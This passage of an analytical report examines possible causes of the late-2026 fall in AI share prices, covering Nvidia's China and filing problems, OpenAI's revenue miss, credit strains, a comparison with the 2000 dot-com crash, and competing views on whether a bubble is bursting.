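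That committee matters because some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had ended up in China despite American restrictions. Senators questioned Huang about this on 3 December. Nvidia's forecast for its next quarter leaves out data-centre computing sales in China, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). But the forecast would still include sales to buyers elsewhere who smuggled the chips into China, and stricter enforcement could reduce those sales.

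The accounting inquiry could do more damage to the case for AI shares than the scandal could. The US financial regulator is investigating the accounts that report Nvidia's sales, and those sales are the strongest evidence that demand for AI computing is still growing. On 4 December the news site Semafor said that Nvidia would probably miss that day's deadline for its quarterly filing, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). Investors had less reason to rely on Nvidia's figures than a month earlier, although a late filing does not mean that the figures are wrong.

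Nvidia's troubles cannot explain the fall in the whole market. Even if Nvidia had made up 15% of the Nasdaq Composite, its 47.5% fall would have lowered the index by only about 7%, but the index fell almost 18%. Intel, which competes with Nvidia and might have gained from its problems, fell even further from its high.

### OpenAI's revenue

Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) links OpenAI's failure to meet its own revenue target to a muted response to its latest model, GPT-6.2.

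Investors reacted strongly to this news. SoftBank, a Japanese company that invested early in OpenAI, was up 15% at one point in Tokyo on 4 December but finished the day down 7%, a 19% fall from the day's high. Oracle, one of OpenAI's main suppliers of computing, reached its lowest price in more than three years. CoreWeave lost 12.2%. These falls are some of the best evidence that doubts about demand were moving prices, although the news about Nvidia's filing came out the same day. The OpenAI news cannot explain why the fall in AI shares began two months earlier. Outsiders also may never have known OpenAI's target, so the miss does not show that they had expected too much.

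### Whether the technology was failing

A failure of the technology probably did not cause the fall in AI shares, because sales were still growing and models were still improving. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to 25 October was 103% higher than a year earlier, and the company expected growth of about 75% in its next financial year. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, beating the previous record of 169.

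The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus holds that the technology is still part of the problem. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) repeats his earlier warning that language models are unreliable and says that studies of companies' poor returns bear it out. He accepts that the models may be improving, but doubts that they will improve fast enough to justify the investment. Much of his case is about business, including his 2023 prediction that developers would use similar methods, none would keep a lasting advantage, and price wars would make profits hard to earn.

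His prediction about prices was good, but it concerns who profits, and it could come true however capable the models became. Unreliability may well have slowed sales to some businesses, but it is a poor explanation of a sudden fall in October, because the models were less reliable a year earlier, when investors were still bidding up the shares. Mathis (2026), in *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?*, found on 26 October that Wall Street still believed AI would "transform markets and the economy", while investors were "pulling back funding".

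### How well each explanation fits

According to the argument about misjudged implications, investors will keep their faith in a technology but lose faith in the forecasts of demand, timing and profit. That describes October fairly well. Some of the evidence against the forecasts was public before the fall, including the price cuts that began in July and the large gap between the hyperscalers' spending and the model developers' revenue. Nvidia's case is harder to explain, because its profits had not disappointed anyone. Its shareholders must have been anticipating a time when its customers might buy less.

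Reasonable investors learning from new information could have done the same. They might have thought in September that AI revenue would probably keep growing fast, then considered it less likely when Anthropic's growth slowed and OpenAI's stalled. Share prices would look the same in either case, so they cannot show whether investors made a mistake or had bad luck.

In Pástor and Veronesi's learning model, shares can fall while profits are still rising, because adoption spreads the technology's risks to the whole economy. Nvidia followed this pattern in the autumn of 2026, although Gutierrez and Ready had found no sign of it in earlier AI share prices. The model also predicts that AI shares will move more closely with the rest of the market. But health-care shares rose 24% between late April and late November, and most shares outside technology held up on 4 December. This counts strongly against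 the model, because investors were treating the danger as one they could escape by selling AI shares and buying something else.

A coordinated exit by investors who already thought prices were too high would explain why so much selling happened on 20 November, three days after Nvidia reported excellent results. Mark Hackett of the financial company Nationwide called Anthropic's share sale a "sentiment inflection point". Everyone knew the date of the sale in advance, which makes it a poor signal in Abreu and Brunnermeier's theory, but nobody knew how the shares would trade. When they fell, each investor could see that others were selling too. The theory explains less of the six weeks of losses before that. Testing it properly requires records of who sold, and large American funds do not have to report their end-of-December holdings until February 2027.

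If the credit explanation is right, the companies that depend most on borrowing should lose most. Oracle's shares had fallen 60% from their high by late November, while Microsoft and Amazon lost between 7% and 8% in the week to 20 November, a bad week for the whole industry. Nvidia fits this pattern less well because it has plenty of cash, but its customers borrow, and their lenders' caution could reduce its future sales. Credit therefore explains the differences between companies better than it explains why investors turned against the industry.

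### The comparison with 2000

In *Has the AI Bubble Already Burst?*, the Wall Street Journal columnist Mackintosh (2026) compared technology companies that were publicly traded during both booms. The table shows how far each company's shares had fallen from their high by the end of 2000 and by late November 2026.

| Company | Fall in 2000 | Fall in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 60% | 64% |
| Oracle | 37% | 60% |
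| Cisco | 52% | 30% |
| Micron | 63% | 53% |
| Qualcomm | 54% | 42% |
| Seagate | 37% | 60% |
| Nvidia | 62% | 48% |

The average is 52% for 2000 and 51% for 2026. The S&P 500 had lost almost 15% from its high by the end of 2000, compared with 12% in 2026, and in both years investors moved into safer industries. Mackintosh concludes that no one could tell from these figures alone which fall was a burst bubble.

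The resemblance is partly due to the choice of companies. All seven survived the dot-com crash, so the list leaves out eToys and the other companies that lost everything. It also leaves out the largest hyperscalers and OpenAI, which has no public share price. The broader market fell more slowly in 2026 than in 2000. The Nasdaq lost 34% in the five weeks after its peak in March 2000, about twice what it lost in the six weeks after Nvidia's record high.

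The more important difference is that a recession followed in 2001, after the fall of 2000, and brought more selling. American economic data were mixed in late 2026. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, but unemployment fell to 4%, partly because people had left the workforce.

### Baker's case and the case against it

The economist Baker (2026) argues in *The AI Bubble* that a bubble is deflating and that this is good news. He compares a bubble to central planners who pour money into outdated factories, and says that the damage grows the longer it lasts. By 23 November, Nvidia's shares had fallen 32.7% since the start of the year, CoreWeave's 44.8% and Oracle's 48.1%. Baker considers the scandal the least of Nvidia's problems. He gives more weight to its sales to Chinese front companies, which he puts at tens of billions of dollars, and to deals in which Huang helped finance the AI industry.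 He doubted that a successor would continue those deals, but the board reinstated Huang the same day.

Baker expects AI shares to fall much further, though he allows for a partial recovery. He doesn't estimate what the shares are worth, so his figures show how much investors have lost but not how much further the shares should fall.

The best reply is that Nvidia's share price had not risen out of proportion to its profits. Bloomberg's *Nvidia on Verge of Becoming First Company With $6 Trillion Market Value* (2026) describes its valuation as close to its lowest in several years, even with the shares at a record high. Unlike Cisco's shareholders in 2000, Nvidia's needed only for its current profits to last and grow modestly. If Nvidia meets its own forecast, people who sold because they feared a bubble will have sold at a very low price.

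This reply refutes the claim that Nvidia was another Cisco, but it is weaker as a defence of the AI boom. A low price-earnings ratio will not protect Nvidia's shareholders if its customers can no longer afford chips.

### Why a few weeks of prices cannot settle the question

Shares in Nvidia, Oracle and several other companies have already fallen a long way, but on 4 December Nvidia's record high was only 59 days old, so nobody can know yet whether this is a bubble bursting or a dip.

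British railway shares recovered within a few years of a fall of similar size in the 1830s. The Nasdaq also rebounded from such a fall in the summer of 2000, but then dropped much further. A recovery in early 2027 would therefore not prove that AI shares had been worth their October price. Nor would a further fall prove that they had been overpriced, since a recession or a war can lower the value of a soundly priced company too.

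The companies' revenue over the next few years will be more informative than their share prices. If customers' payments catch up with the spending on data centres, the investors who sold in November misjudged the technology's implications, and the October enthusiasts were roughly right. If Nvidia's customers cut their orders because the revenue never came, the sellers were right about a weakness that had not yet appeared in Nvidia's results.
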